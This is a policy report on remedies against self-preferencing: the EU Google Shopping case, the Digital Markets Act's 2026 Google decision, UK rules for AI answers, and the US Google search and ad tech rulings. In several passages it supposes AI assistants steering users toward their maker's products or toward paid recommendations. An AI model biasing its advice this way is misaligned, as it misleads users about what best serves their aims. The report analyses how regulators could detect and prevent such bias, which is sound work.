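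Google argued that the Commission had objected to unequal access to an attractive part of the page. If every service had the same access, the unequal treatment "falls away", in the words quoted in Hausfeld's *EU Shopping judgment*. Critics replied that the box was itself a comparison service, since people could compare products and prices there without visiting another website. On that view, equal treatment would have let rivals fill a box from their own indexes with their own software, but Google had only let them supply offers to its box. Google pointed to passages in the decision stating that the box was not a comparison service in itself. Both sides could find support in the decision because the Commission had set a principle without specifying how to apply it.

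### Whether the unit's bids are real costs

Rival services objected that an auction can't be fair when the auctioneer owns one of the bidders. In an open letter quoted by PYMNTS, they described Google Shopping's bids as internal accounting, "paid from one Google pocket into another".

In a simplified example, a shop pays €1.00 for each click on its headphones, and any comparison service spends 20 cents per click on its own costs. If an independent service pays Google 75 cents for the click, it keeps 5 cents. If it pays 40 cents, it keeps 40, so the price determines whether it has a viable business. Google Shopping Europe would keep the same amounts, but its payment goes to Google's auction and stays within the company, so the group has 80 cents at either price.

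Google's shopping unit can also raise its competitors' costs in auctions it loses. In an auction where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, a rival might win a click for 50 cents. If Google's unit enters a losing bid of 70 cents, the rival pays 70, and Google earns another 20 cents. Hoppner's *Google's (Non-) Compliance with the EU Shopping Decision* (2020) argues that Google could use its unit to drive up prices this way, but gives no proof that it did.

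When Google's own unit wins a place, Google gives up whatever a rival would have paid for it, so the rivals overstated when they wrote that the bids cost Google nothing. The promise to make a profit also stops the unit from bidding more than shops pay it. But it would allow a profit of a fraction of a cent, and an independent company could not survive on that.

Google could have ended this problem by selling the unit, since a new owner would bid real money like any other service. But the auction would still have taken most of the services' earnings. Hoppner compares it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which no service can risk stopping its bids although all would be better off if everyone bid less. Google would also still have controlled the box and kept the record of everything users clicked on there.

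### Rivals' share of places and clicks

Only about a dozen of an estimated 200 to 300 comparison services in Europe had joined when the auction opened. The figures the Commission published afterward rose steeply. The early 2018 figures come from Ecommerce News' *EU*, the next two rows from White's *Google Sends More Shopping Search Traffic to Rivals, EU Says* (2020), and the last from a Commission official's speech cited by Hoppner.

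| Date | Boxes with a rival's offer | Share of clicks on rivals' offers |
|---|---|---|
| February and March 2018 | 15% | 2.5% |
| June 2018 | one third | about 6% |
| January 2020 | 79.7% | 44.6% |
| September 2020 | not given | 47% |

The head of the unit that had led the investigation called Google Shopping a case "where we see the remedy working", according to Shearman & Sterling. PYMNTS reported that Vestager said there was no "non-compliance case", though the Commission would keep monitoring the figures.

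But those clicks went to shops, and Foundem had complained about visitors to comparison websites. According to Hoppner, only about 1% of clicks in the box were on the small links to a comparison service, and more than half of those links led to Google's own. Rivals' websites therefore received less than 0.5% of the clicks. Vestager acknowledged in November 2019 that shops were getting more clicks but that rival comparison services still weren't getting much traffic. The chief executive of Kelkoo, one of the larger rivals, saw no meaningful change in how many people used services other than Google's.

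Many of the new bidders were also not the kind of service the Commission had set out to protect. Google's lawyers counted more than 600 participating services, which placed adverts for over 30,000 shops. Hoppner writes that most of these services were marketing agencies that had put up a token comparison website to qualify, and that the established service idealo alone listed 50,000 shops. The General Court had noticed the same effect in an earlier version of the box, which comparison services could enter only if they stopped competing with Google and became its customers.

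Data from 25 comparison services suggest that the remedy did little for their finances. Between June 2017 and June 2020, the profit they made on visitors from Google's ordinary results fell by 51.4%. Clicks bought in the box were less than half as profitable as those visitors, and the profitability of these clicks nearly halved as auction prices rose. This evidence comes from interested parties, since Hoppner's law firm, Hausfeld, represented complainants and the services supplied their own figures. Some of the decline may also reflect shoppers' move to large marketplaces such as Amazon. But Google itself told the court that it had not changed or removed the formulas that demoted rivals in the ordinary results, so the remedy dealt with the box but left the demotions in place.

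In November 2020, 135 companies and 30 industry associations told the Commission in a letter that Google was still not complying. Vestager said in 2021 that the Commission did not intend to open a non-compliance investigation. The Commission instead pursued Google's results pages under a new law, the Digital Markets Act, and reached a decision on Google Search in 2026.

### Which changes affect what users click on

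The Commission's monthly figures can't show why people clicked where they did. Hyman and colleagues looked at real results pages in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, then tested mock pages on users. In their searches for everyday products such as coffee and shampoo, Google's unit held 49% of the places in European boxes that mixed its offers with rivals'. In the United States, where the order did not apply, Google held every place in the box. The European sample is small because a product box appeared in only 19% of the searches.

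On the mock pages, the researchers varied the box's name and design and the order of the services, and recorded the share of users who clicked on each.

| What the page showed | Clicked on Google Shopping | Clicked on the other service |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrated box named Google Shopping | 23.1% | none shown |
| Similar box named Netcompare, an invented service | none shown | 21.1% |
| Plain links only, with a rival comparison website on top | 3.5% | 3.9% |
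| Split box, Google left and Kelkoo right | 12.8% | 10.1% |
| Split box, Kelkoo left and Google right | 8.6% | 15.7% |
| Split box, Google left and Amazon right | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Split box, Amazon left and Google right | 9.0% | 23.0% |

Users clicked on a fictitious company's box almost as often as on Google's. They were responding to the pictures and prices, and clicks collapsed when these were removed. Kelkoo's box got more clicks than Google's when it was on the left and fewer when it was on the right, while Amazon, a much stronger brand, got more clicks than Google on either side. In an earlier simulation, Hyman and Franklyn had also found that clearer labels made little difference. Similarly, Salvi and colleagues found that labels on sponsored books had no significant effect. These results suggest that a small link reading "By Kelkoo" was unlikely to bring Kelkoo many visitors.

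Showing rivals' links alongside Google's own unit may do little for rivals if the two are not designed equally. When Hyman and colleagues searched for flights, hotels and restaurants, 98% of the European pages showed both a Google unit and a box of links to rivals. The 2017 order did not require this, because it covered only shopping. For flights, the rivals' box contained names and logos, while Google's unit listed airlines and prices and had a form already filled in for the trip.

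The experiment recorded only the first click on an imitation page, so it can't show whether people went back to try another result or bought anything better. FairSearch, a lobbying group formed by Google's competitors, helped fund the research, but Hyman and colleagues find a modest effect on clicks and doubt that it justified the cost of the litigation. They also point out that regulators could test a remedy this way before imposing it, and say they know of no evidence that any do. The Commission let Google choose the remedy's design, and Google had far more experience than the Commission in measuring how design affects clicks.

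### What the auction did for shoppers

Neither the Commission's figures nor the click tests measure whether shoppers ended up with better products. There is no particular reason to expect that the auction helped them do so, because a shop with a high margin can afford to bid more, and it often has a high margin because it charges more. Hoppner cites a 2019 analysis in which products in the box cost on average 14% more than the same products on other comparison websites. The exact figure deserves caution because he cites it on behalf of Google's opponents, but an auction of this kind would tend to favor higher-priced offers.

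Shoppers could scroll past Google's shopping box, but an assistant might name only one pair of headphones. If its maker auctioned that recommendation on equal terms to every seller, including its own shop, it would go to whoever paid most. The assistant would then be steering its users even though rivals were treated equally. To keep the assistant loyal to its users, an equal-treatment order would also have to ban payment for recommendations or require that they be based on the user's own aims.

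## The Digital Markets Act's ban on self-preferencing and the 2026 Google decision

The Google Shopping case took almost fifteen years, from Foundem's complaint in 2009 to the final judgment in 2024, and it covered one service of one company. The EU's Digital Markets Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), sets out the duties of the largest platforms in advance. It turns the principle of equal treatment from the Google Shopping case into a general duty, which the European Commission can enforce without first proving that a company dominates a market or that its conduct harmed anyone.

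### Who has to obey the Act

The Act binds large platform companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. It lists ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, social networks, operating systems, browsers and virtual assistants. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if the company and its service meet thresholds for size and reach. The company must have had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the past three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and must offer the service in at least three member states. The service must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU for three years running. A company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate one that falls below the thresholds after an investigation.

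The duties apply only to the services named in a company's designation. In September 2023 the Commission designated Alphabet, Google's parent, and named eight services, including Google Search, Google Shopping, Google Maps and Android. It did not name the Gemini assistant. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* lists six other gatekeepers: Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

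### Ranking, data and the last resort

Article 6(5) bans self-preferencing. In ranking and the related crawling and indexing, a gatekeeper may not treat its own services and products more favourably than similar ones from other companies. It must also rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory terms. This is stricter than the law applied in the shopping case, where the Court of Justice stressed that a dominant company does not necessarily break the law by favouring its own products.

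Article 5(2), which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* reproduces, also forbids a gatekeeper to combine personal data from a designated service with personal data from its other services. Facebook and Instagram are designated services, so Meta apparently can't add what Europeans tell its assistant to their Facebook advertising profiles unless they consent. The consent exception is the rule's weak point. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for making people choose between consenting to combined data and paying for a subscription without adverts.

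Article 6(2) protects sellers by barring a gatekeeper from using non-public data that businesses generate on its platform to compete with them. Amazon, for example, may not study an outside seller's headphone sales to decide which headphones to make itself. The data include what customers search for and click on, and presumably their conversations with Rufus about that seller's headphones, since Rufus is part of the shop.

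The Act doesn't limit what a gatekeeper may own, and the Commission can order structural separation only under Article 18, which covers systematic non-compliance. The Commission must have issued at least three non-compliance decisions against the gatekeeper within eight years, and the gatekeeper must have kept or strengthened its position. After a further investigation, which should take about a year, the Commission may impose any conduct or structural remedy that is proportionate and necessary. It may also temporarily ban the gatekeeper from buying other digital businesses, which could include makers of assistants.

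Khan would use separation because a conflict of interest exists, whereas the Act allows it in response to repeated offences. The Commission issued two decisions against Google on the same day in July 2026, one on its search results and one on its Play app store. A third would meet the Act's condition on the number of decisions.

### How the Commission tested Google's results page

The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the decision on search, identifies nine services that Google ranked more favourably than similar ones from other companies. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 153-page text. Six services help people find something to buy or visit: Google's units for products, flights, trains, lodging and local places, and Google Maps. The other three provide translations, sports results and games, including a solitaire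 game playable on the results page.

The Commission first asked whether Google offered a service distinct from its search engine. By law, a search engine searches, in principle, all websites and returns results related to a query. A unit on the results page counts as a separate service if people can use it to filter and compare offers they might buy, or to do something other than search, such as translate a phrase. A unit can also count as separate because of where its information comes from. Google fills its sports panel mostly with data licensed from selected suppliers, so the panel doesn't come from a search of all websites.

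The Commission then checked whether other companies offered similar services that also appeared in the results. It judged similarity by what a service does, without asking whether users would switch between them. Finally, it compared how prominently the services were displayed. Google's units had higher positions, richer pictures and more controls. For example, a search for headphones brought up a unit with prices, ratings, shipping costs and returns policies, and a dedicated Products tab at the top of the page. A rival comparison website could get an enhanced link but no tab.

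The finding on products covers both paid and free listings. The Commission had not challenged the auction box that Google introduced in 2017, but it found that the same kind of box did not comply with the Digital Markets Act because Google decided which partners could supply offers to it. The Commission made this finding without measuring how much traffic rivals had lost or whether users ended up with worse products.

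### What Google argued

Google argued that it was free to show prices and maps because the Act defines search results to include information in any format, even a direct answer. It said that a search engine must at least search all websites, but that this requirement did not restrict what a search engine could show. Google also argued that a separate service exists only if people use it for a different purpose, and that the Commission would have to establish this with evidence about users.

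The Commission accepted that results can take any format, but it judged a unit's purpose by its functions rather than by surveys of what users thought they were doing. This makes the rule easier to enforce, though it gives less information about what users want. They may like having hotel prices on the results page, whatever the legal category. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission closed its Google case after giving most weight to whether the results page had improved.

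Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, publicly presented compliance as the removal of features people use, according to PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal, says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026). Teresa Ribera, the EU competition commissioner, replied in effect that products should succeed because they are better, "not because they're owned by the company running the search engine".

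### The fine and the delay

The Commission fined Google €460 million for the search breach and €430 million for restrictions in the Play store. The search fine was about 0.13% of Alphabet's 2025 turnover of roughly €357 billion. The Act allowed a fine of up to 10%, or about €36 billion. The Commission's only mitigating factor was the novelty of such cases. It rejected Google's argument that novelty ruled out any fine, and found that Google "could not have been unaware" of the breach.

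The order to stop puts more pressure on Google than the fine does. Google had 60 days to comply and had to explain how it would do so. It could either give similar third-party services the same prominence as its own or stop giving its own that prominence. If it fails to comply, the Commission can, by a separate decision, impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of Google's average daily turnover, or about €49 million, for each day of delay.

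Google had to comply from 7 March 2024, and the Commission opened its investigation 18 days later. The Commission aimed to finish within a year but took 28 months. In that time it met Google ten times, and Google kept describing the same measures in its annual compliance reports. Kirkwood reports in *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (2026) that regulators wanted to give Google more time to propose solutions, and that American officials were pressing the EU over the Act in trade talks. EU officials deny that trade affected the timing.

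This was still much faster than the shopping case, but slow for assistants, whose makers replace their models several times a year. A decision after 28 months would describe a model that nobody uses any more, so the order would also have to cover the maker's future conduct, as the Google order does by forbidding anything with an equivalent effect.

Max Bank of the campaign group Rebalance Now responded to the decision by calling for Google to sell its advertising business. Separation would take longer still. If a third case took as long as this one and the Article 18 investigation took another year, the Commission could not order a sale until about forty months after opening that case.

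### What changed on the page

On 8 September 2026, within the 60 days, Google introduced new results pages in Europe. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* (2026), approved comparison services supply the offers on pages for products, hotels, flights, trains and buses. Google shows the top-ranked service's offers in full, with photos and prices where available, and users can switch to another service. A click takes users to the comparison service's own website, which clicks in the auction box had seldom done. Shops, hotels and airlines get a separate unit, but only when the comparison unit also appears.

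*Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* (Foo, Reuters) reports that Google called this the largest drop in the quality of its search engine in 29 years. Google said that tests with millions of Europeans had shown high dissatisfaction because people had to retype their queries. It also said that earlier changes under the Act had cut free direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that every figure behind the warning is Google's own. Google also chose the design and had an interest in showing that regulation harms users.

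The complaint could still be partly right. Travellers who want to book directly with a hotel now have to look below the comparison services, and the hotels' own listings no longer show real-time prices. The Act protects rival intermediaries, whose interests differ from those of the person searching. Google's algorithm still chooses which comparison service appears in full. A conduct rule with the same aim for AI assistants could require ChatGPT to pass a question about headphones to a rival shopping service, even if that service gave no better advice.

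In July the Commission had called Google's tests for free listings "substantial progress towards compliance", but it was still assessing the changes to shopping adverts and sports results. When the new pages went live, it had not said whether they complied. CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), issued on the day of the decision, had identified compliance in practice as the unresolved issue.

Google said in July that it was considering an appeal, which would not suspend its duty to comply. The appeal it announced in September concerned separate orders, covered in Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). One of them requires Google to share anonymised search data with competitors, and the European Commission says AI chatbots with search functions are among those entitled to receive it. A chatbot maker can therefore benefit from the Act as Google's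 competitor without having to treat the shops it recommends equally.

### Assistants inside designated services

The search decision doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, although both answer shopping questions on Google's own pages. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) mentions only that Google had proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to them and that talks would continue. The Initiative for Neutral Search, which campaigns for equal treatment in search, warned that leaving out these AI features would let Google undermine fairness again.

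There is a good argument that the Act already covers AI assistants. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* argues that the Act applies when a gatekeeper builds AI into a designated service, and AI Mode is part of Google Search. By the same reasoning, Amazon's duties would cover Rufus, because it recommends products inside Amazon's designated marketplace. Article 6(5) would apply if Rufus put Amazon's own headphones ahead of better ones from another seller.

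It is unclear whether an AI answer counts as a service distinct from search. A Frankfurt court took a narrow view in a case about an AI Overview, Rijo reports, and left open whether such summaries fall within the definition of a search engine. If the summary is just a search result, Google isn't favouring a separate service by showing it. The July reasoning suggests a distinction between an answer that summarises web pages about headphones, which looks like search, and one that lets the user compare live offers from Google's own product feeds, which looks much like the products unit. That test catches shopping features but might miss a plain sentence recommending a Google phone. For that sentence, the Commission would do better to treat the phone as the favoured product, since Article 6(5) covers products as well as services.

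### Does the Act cover ChatGPT?

A standalone assistant needs its own designation. The Act's "virtual assistant" category covers software that responds to requests or questions by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. The definition fits voice assistants such as Siri, but it also covers written questions. An assistant that only answers from its training data arguably falls outside it, because it doesn't give access to other services. ChatGPT fits the definition much better now that it connects users to outside apps and helps them buy things.

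Hausfeld thinks the category could cover both ChatGPT and Claude. Göhsl (2025), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, considers it "by no means certain" that the Act applies to AI agents, because their business models differ from those of the platforms it was written for. CERRE's *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI* (2025) examines whether agents fit a category such as virtual assistant, and then whether the duties would make sense for them.

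The number of business users could decide whether the presumption applies to ChatGPT. Under the Act, a virtual assistant's business users are the developers who make an app available through it, and ChatGPT would need at least 10,000 of them in the EU. Shops that appear in its answers don't count, and neither do advertisers. A search engine's business users are the businesses whose websites are in its index, and ChatGPT would easily meet the threshold on that count.

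This gives some weight to ChatGPT's designation in August as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which defines a search engine in nearly the same words as the Digital Markets Act. The designation does not make OpenAI a gatekeeper, but it would be awkward for the Commission to call ChatGPT a search engine under one law but not the other. The turnover and three-year conditions could still delay a gatekeeper designation, although the Commission can act earlier.

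The Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to consumer protection, and to keep a public archive of its adverts showing who paid for them and the main targeting criteria. These duties start four months after designation, at about the end of December 2026. The archive should help researchers check which Europeans see ChatGPT's adverts and why. But the Act doesn't ban self-preferencing, and the archive won't cover answers in which ChatGPT favours OpenAI's own products.

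Parliament and the EU's member governments would have to agree to add a category for AI assistants to the Act. The Commission can investigate and propose one. The Act also requires regular reviews, the first due by 3 May 2026, according to the European Commission. In July the Commission was still working with the existing categories and discussing with Google how they apply to AI answers.

### Ranking when there is only one answer

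The Act's definition of "ranking" covers the relative prominence of goods and services offered through a virtual assistant, "irrespective of whether only one result is presented or communicated". An assistant that names one pair of headphones has therefore ranked it above every pair it left out. The drafters were presumably thinking of voice assistants, which read out a single result, but the clause fits chatbots just as well.

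The definition establishes what counts as ranking, but the Commission must still prove unequal treatment. On Google's page, the Commission could point to fixed features such as the position of a box or a missing tab. Assistants have a few such features. If an assistant offers one-tap buying only for its maker's headphones, or fetches live prices only from its maker's shop, an inspector can see this in a single conversation.

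Bias in which products an assistant recommends shows up only across many conversations. Suppose an assistant recommends its maker's headphones in 60% of answers, and would do so in 50% if it had no stake in them. By the usual statistical standards, an auditor would need nearly 400 answers from each version, with and without the stake, to detect the difference reliably. An outsider can't run the version without the stake. The Act, however, lets the Commission demand data, algorithms and information about a company's testing. The Commission could ask for the assistant's hidden instructions and training rewards, and order the comparison.

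Article 6(5) is harder to apply to sponsored recommendations, because its central ban only stops a gatekeeper from favoring its own products over other companies' products. A headphone brand that pays for a recommendation is a third party, like the brand it displaces. The article also requires fair and non-discriminatory ranking, which might cover the payment, but an open auction on equal terms could satisfy that requirement.

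### Britain's rule for AI answers

Britain has gone further than the EU in bringing AI answers within a ranking rule. Under a 2024 law, the Competition and Markets Authority can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then write conduct requirements for it, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. In October 2025 it gave Google that status in general search and included AI Overviews and AI Mode, so Google can't avoid the regime by arguing that an AI answer isn't a search result.

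In January 2026 the authority proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly, to demonstrate that it does so, including in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and to give businesses an effective way to complain. Making Google demonstrate fairness suits AI answers because Google can run the repeated comparisons that an outsider can't. The requirement would still mainly protect businesses that want to appear in the results, and a user who gets poor advice is unlikely to know there is anything to complain about.

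The authority left the Gemini assistant out of the designation but promised to keep that under review. The regime therefore covers a British shopper's request for headphones in Google's AI Mode, but not the same request in Gemini.

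## Google in court: conduct orders instead of a break-up

Two American judges have recently declined to make Google sell part of its business. After proving an illegal monopoly in each case, the government asked for divestiture as the remedy. Divestiture is the forced sale of a business to a new owner, and it is how a court brings about ownership separation.

### Search: the sale of Chrome and the payments for defaults

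In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta in Washington held that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in general search. Google paid phone makers, mobile networks and browser developers more than $26 billion in 2021 to make it their default search engine, under contracts that in practice shut out rivals. The Justice Department and the states that sued alongside it asked Mehta to order Google to sell its Chrome browser immediately, and to sell its Android phone operating system if competition had not substantially increased after five years.

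Chrome uses Google Search by default, and about 20% of American searches go through that default. The argument for selling the browser was that a new owner could offer the default position to another search engine.

Mehta refused both sales on 2 September 2025 in the *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He wrote that courts order a sale in such cases only when milder measures would probably fail, which the government had not shown. He also wanted stronger proof that the illegal contracts had kept Google dominant, since good search results and steady investment had helped too. Google had broken the law through its contracts, not by owning Chrome. More than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, the only market at issue.

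Mehta's practical objection was that selling Chrome would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". Chrome depends on Google's systems for sign-in, data storage, security and updates, and he doubted that a buyer could recreate them without making the browser worse. The benefit also looked small, because the government's own economist expected the sale to shift only about 7% of the market to rivals.

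The government also asked for a ban on nearly all payments to partners. Mehta thought the reasons for the ban were sound but rejected it, because most partners would probably keep Google as the default even without payment. Google would save billions, including most of what it paid Apple (an estimated $20 billion worldwide in 2022). Partners that did switch would earn less from weaker search engines, which might raise phone prices. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that losing the payments could put it out of business.

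These payments resemble a fee for an assistant's recommendation, because Apple chooses a default for iPhone users and takes money from one of the candidates. An Apple executive testified that the company would still have to pick Google because it is best for customers. That may be true, but the payment makes it hard to check. Banning the payments would remove that doubt, but Mehta feared that consumers would bear part of the cost.

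Instead of ordering a sale, Mehta barred exclusive contracts and limited default deals to a year at a time. Google must share some of its search index and data on users' searches and clicks with "qualified competitors". It must also supply them with search results and search adverts on ordinary commercial terms. A committee of technical experts helps the government enforce the judgment, which lasts six years.

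### How AI competition shaped the search ruling

No witness at the 2023 trial testified that generative AI threatened search engines in the near term, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing talked mostly about it. Mehta wrote that the technology "changed the course of this case", and it did so in two directions.

Competition from AI helped Google keep the right to pay for default placement. Investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products, so Mehta hoped Google could not simply outbid a better rival. He also didn't want to handicap Google in a field he considered highly competitive. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) argues that AI has since strengthened Google's position instead. The record is more mixed, because ChatGPT has reached more than a billion people without the default placements Google has.

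AI also made the order broader. Google can't require a phone maker to install its Gemini app to get a Play Store licence, or pay one to keep ChatGPT off its phones. AI companies can also qualify for the shared data. Google later proposed narrower definitions, and in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that December, Mehta settled on one that covers any generative AI product if one of its main functions is answering questions on a wide variety of topics. That includes chatbots but excludes products such as the AI features in Google Photos. He also rejected looser contract rules for AI products, according to May (2025) in *US judge enters final judgment in DOJ search monopolization suit against Google*.

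The government also wanted a ban on self-preferencing, which would have stopped Google from favouring Gemini in Chrome. Mehta refused because he had never found such conduct illegal, and he would not "hobble" Google by forbidding what its competitors do. Meta offers its AI through Instagram and WhatsApp, xAI puts Grok in X, and Microsoft builds Copilot into its browser.

The judgment therefore affects which assistants reach users but not what those assistants recommend. Gemini could advise everyone to buy a Google phone without breaching it. Competition between assistants might discourage such advice, but only if users could recognise it. One of the remedies could put more adverts into assistants, since qualifying AI companies can obtain search adverts from Google.

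Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others. Google argues that it won by competing on merit. The two sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

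### Advertising: one company on both sides of the sale

The second case is closer to the conflict of interest in an AI assistant. When somebody opens a news article, an auction often decides within a fraction of a second which advert appears beside it. The news site, or publisher, uses software called an ad server to offer the space and pick a winner. Advertisers bid through buying tools, and an exchange runs the auction. Google owned a leading product at every stage, with DFP as the ad server, Google Ads as the buying tool and AdX as the exchange. It therefore acted for both the sellers and the buyers of advertising space while also running the auction between them.

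Google could use this position in ways that its customers could hardly see. "Last look" let AdX bid after learning the best competing offer. Suppose a headphone brand would pay $3.00 for a space, and the best bid from another exchange is $2.00. AdX can then win at $2.01. If it had to bid without knowing the other offer, it might offer $2.50 to be safe, and the publisher would get 49 cents more. "First look" let AdX buy some spaces before other exchanges could bid at all. Google's pricing rules also stopped publishers from setting different minimum prices for different buyers.

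In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' ad servers and ad exchanges and had tied the two products together. She rejected a separate claim about the advertisers' side of the market. Google served an estimated 91% of the adverts delivered by publishers' ad servers worldwide in 2022, and its exchange, AdX, had charged a 20% fee for more than a decade, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals*.

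The government wanted Google to sell AdX within twelve months and to publish, under a neutral administrator, the code DFP uses to pick the final winner. If that did not work, Google might have to sell the rest of DFP after three years. *Explaining divestiture* (Rijo, 2026) sets out this plan. The government also asked for half of Google's revenue from the two products to go into a fund, partly to help publishers switch.

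On 2 September 2026 Brinkema refused to order any sale or the publication of the code. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her conclusion that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed". According to Montoya, who favoured a break-up, the judge reasoned that a sale would be complex and laborious, that conduct rules could achieve the same thing, that courts had not used divestiture in tying cases, and that AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway. Brinkema also criticised the government for having no committed buyer, though interested companies had testified that they couldn't commit before examining the business, which is normal for any acquisition.

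### The new auction rules and the dispute over them

Brinkema's order tries to make Google's products deal with rivals as they deal with each other:

- AdX must send real-time bids to rival ad servers, and must connect to Prebid, a free tool that publishers use to collect bids from several exchanges.
- Google must sell DFP and AdX under separate contracts.
- First look, last look and the ban on different minimum prices all have to go.
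- Google Ads may not bid directly into DFP. It has to go through AdX or Prebid.
- Publishers can export their records, including past bids, if they want to leave.

Another rule, close to a duty of loyalty, bars Google from steering bids from Google Ads to its own exchange and ad server unless advertisers' instructions about the return they want call for it. Advertisers' aims would then decide where their money goes, much as a neutrality rule for assistants would try to make users' aims decide what is recommended. A monitor will have access to Google's systems and source code for six years.

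Montoya reports that Brinkema left out nearly all the proposed protections against retaliation and exempted DV360, the buying tool for large advertisers, from the duties to share data and work with rivals. The government had asked for a fifteen-year term.

Brinkema told the two sides to write a joint final judgment. In early October they filed a 41-page document with competing versions of the disputed paragraphs (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ wants AdX open to Prebid in six months*).

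| Question | Justice Department | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Time to open AdX to Prebid and rival ad servers | 6 months | 12 months |
| Start outside the United States | Immediately | After 24 more months |
| When publishers can take their data | While considering a switch | Once committed to a switch |

The third dispute matters because a publisher that can't see its data until it has decided to leave can't work out whether leaving would pay. The two sides also disagree about who should choose the monitor. On 20 October, EconoTimes reported that Brinkema had still not entered the judgment. The Justice Department has praised the remedies but has not ruled out an appeal.

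### Europe's view that the conflict might need a sale

The European Commission had taken a harsher view of the same business, fining Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for favouring AdX since at least 2014. DFP had given AdX the best rival bid in advance, and Google's two buying tools had sent most of their bids to AdX. The Commission ordered Google to stop and to end its conflicts of interest along the whole ad tech chain. Its preliminary view was that only selling part of the business would end those conflicts, but it first gave Google 60 days to propose a remedy.

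In November 2025 Google proposed changing its products but not selling any of its business. Under the proposal, publishers could, for example, set different minimum prices for different bidders. The Commission's 2025 decision combined a fine with a conduct order and left any decision on ownership for later.

European law makes it difficult to order a break-up. Rijo explains that under the general competition rules, the Commission can impose a structural remedy only if no conduct remedy would work equally well, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more. There must also be a substantial risk that the company's structure will cause lasting or repeated breaches. A company that runs an auction and bids in it seems a good candidate for a structural remedy. But if Google offers a plausible set of rules, the Commission has to explain why they would fail, even though no one has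 tried them.

### A French remedy that backfired

France tried such rules earlier. In 2021 its competition authority found that Google's ad server favoured Google's own exchange over rival selling tools, and Google promised to share auction data with rivals on equal terms. In *Gatekeepers and Self-Preferencing*, Decarolis and Li compared large French websites with a synthetic control group, a weighted mix of other websites chosen to resemble them. After the June 2022 deadline for the change, the French sites' advertising revenue and number of advertisers fell markedly relative to the control group.

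Decarolis and Li explain this with a model of a platform that serves publishers and advertisers. Publishers choose the selling tool, but their choice also affects advertisers. The French remedy made rival tools more attractive to publishers without making them work better for advertisers. Some publishers moved to tools that advertisers were less willing to use, and Google had less reason to attract publishers, so both groups lost. They estimate that French advertisers got about ten times as much value from publishers who used Google's tools as from those who used rivals' tools.

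They then simulated other remedies. Raising the value of rival tools to advertisers by less than 1% would have offset the loss. Separating Google's ad server from its selling tool would have produced a net gain if it had narrowed the quality gap on the advertisers' side by more than 5.49%. They concluded that neither kind of remedy is better in general.

The simulated figures depend on the model, and the large gap in value may partly reflect Google's own restrictions on rivals. The observed fall in revenue is stronger evidence, and it suggests that a rule for assistants that helps sellers could likewise leave users worse off. Brinkema's order covers both publishers and advertisers, although the exemption for DV360 weakens it for advertisers.

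### Supervision against disruption

Critics of both American rulings say that a conduct order leaves Google with the same reasons to favour itself and requires a court to watch it for years. They want a sale so that Google has no incentive to offend again. In the advertising case, the government argued that if Google kept its technology, it could go on manipulating the algorithms, according to So (2026) in *Google must rework digital advertising system, Virginia judge rules*. As evidence, it said that Google had repeatedly invented a new tactic when it dropped an old one. Brinkema gave this argument little weight. In Montoya's account, she held that a structural remedy is not meant to provide "certainty" that a monopolist has no incentive to offend again.

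Supervision in the search case has already been contentious. More than a year after the remedies ruling, Google told the court that the government's proposed measures went beyond the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

The judges' concerns about risk were reasonable, especially for Chrome. Rijo cites a Federal Trade Commission study of sales that the agency had required in merger cases between 2006 and 2012. In the study's case studies, every sale of a complete, running business succeeded, while sales of selected assets did less well. Selling Chrome looks more like a sale of selected assets because Chrome relies so heavily on Google's systems. *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (Melamed, 2025) agrees that the court was right not to break up Google in the search case.

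Delay is a weaker argument against a break-up in the advertising case. The government wanted AdX sold within twelve months, and Google now asks for twelve months just to connect it to Prebid. A sale might well have taken longer than planned, but the conduct order is not obviously quicker. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, interviewed in Hendrix (2026), *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, puts much of the blame on the government, which he thinks should have brought engineers who could answer Google's claim that separation was next to impossible. In the same interview, Barry Lynn, who runs the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, calls the remedies "cowardice".

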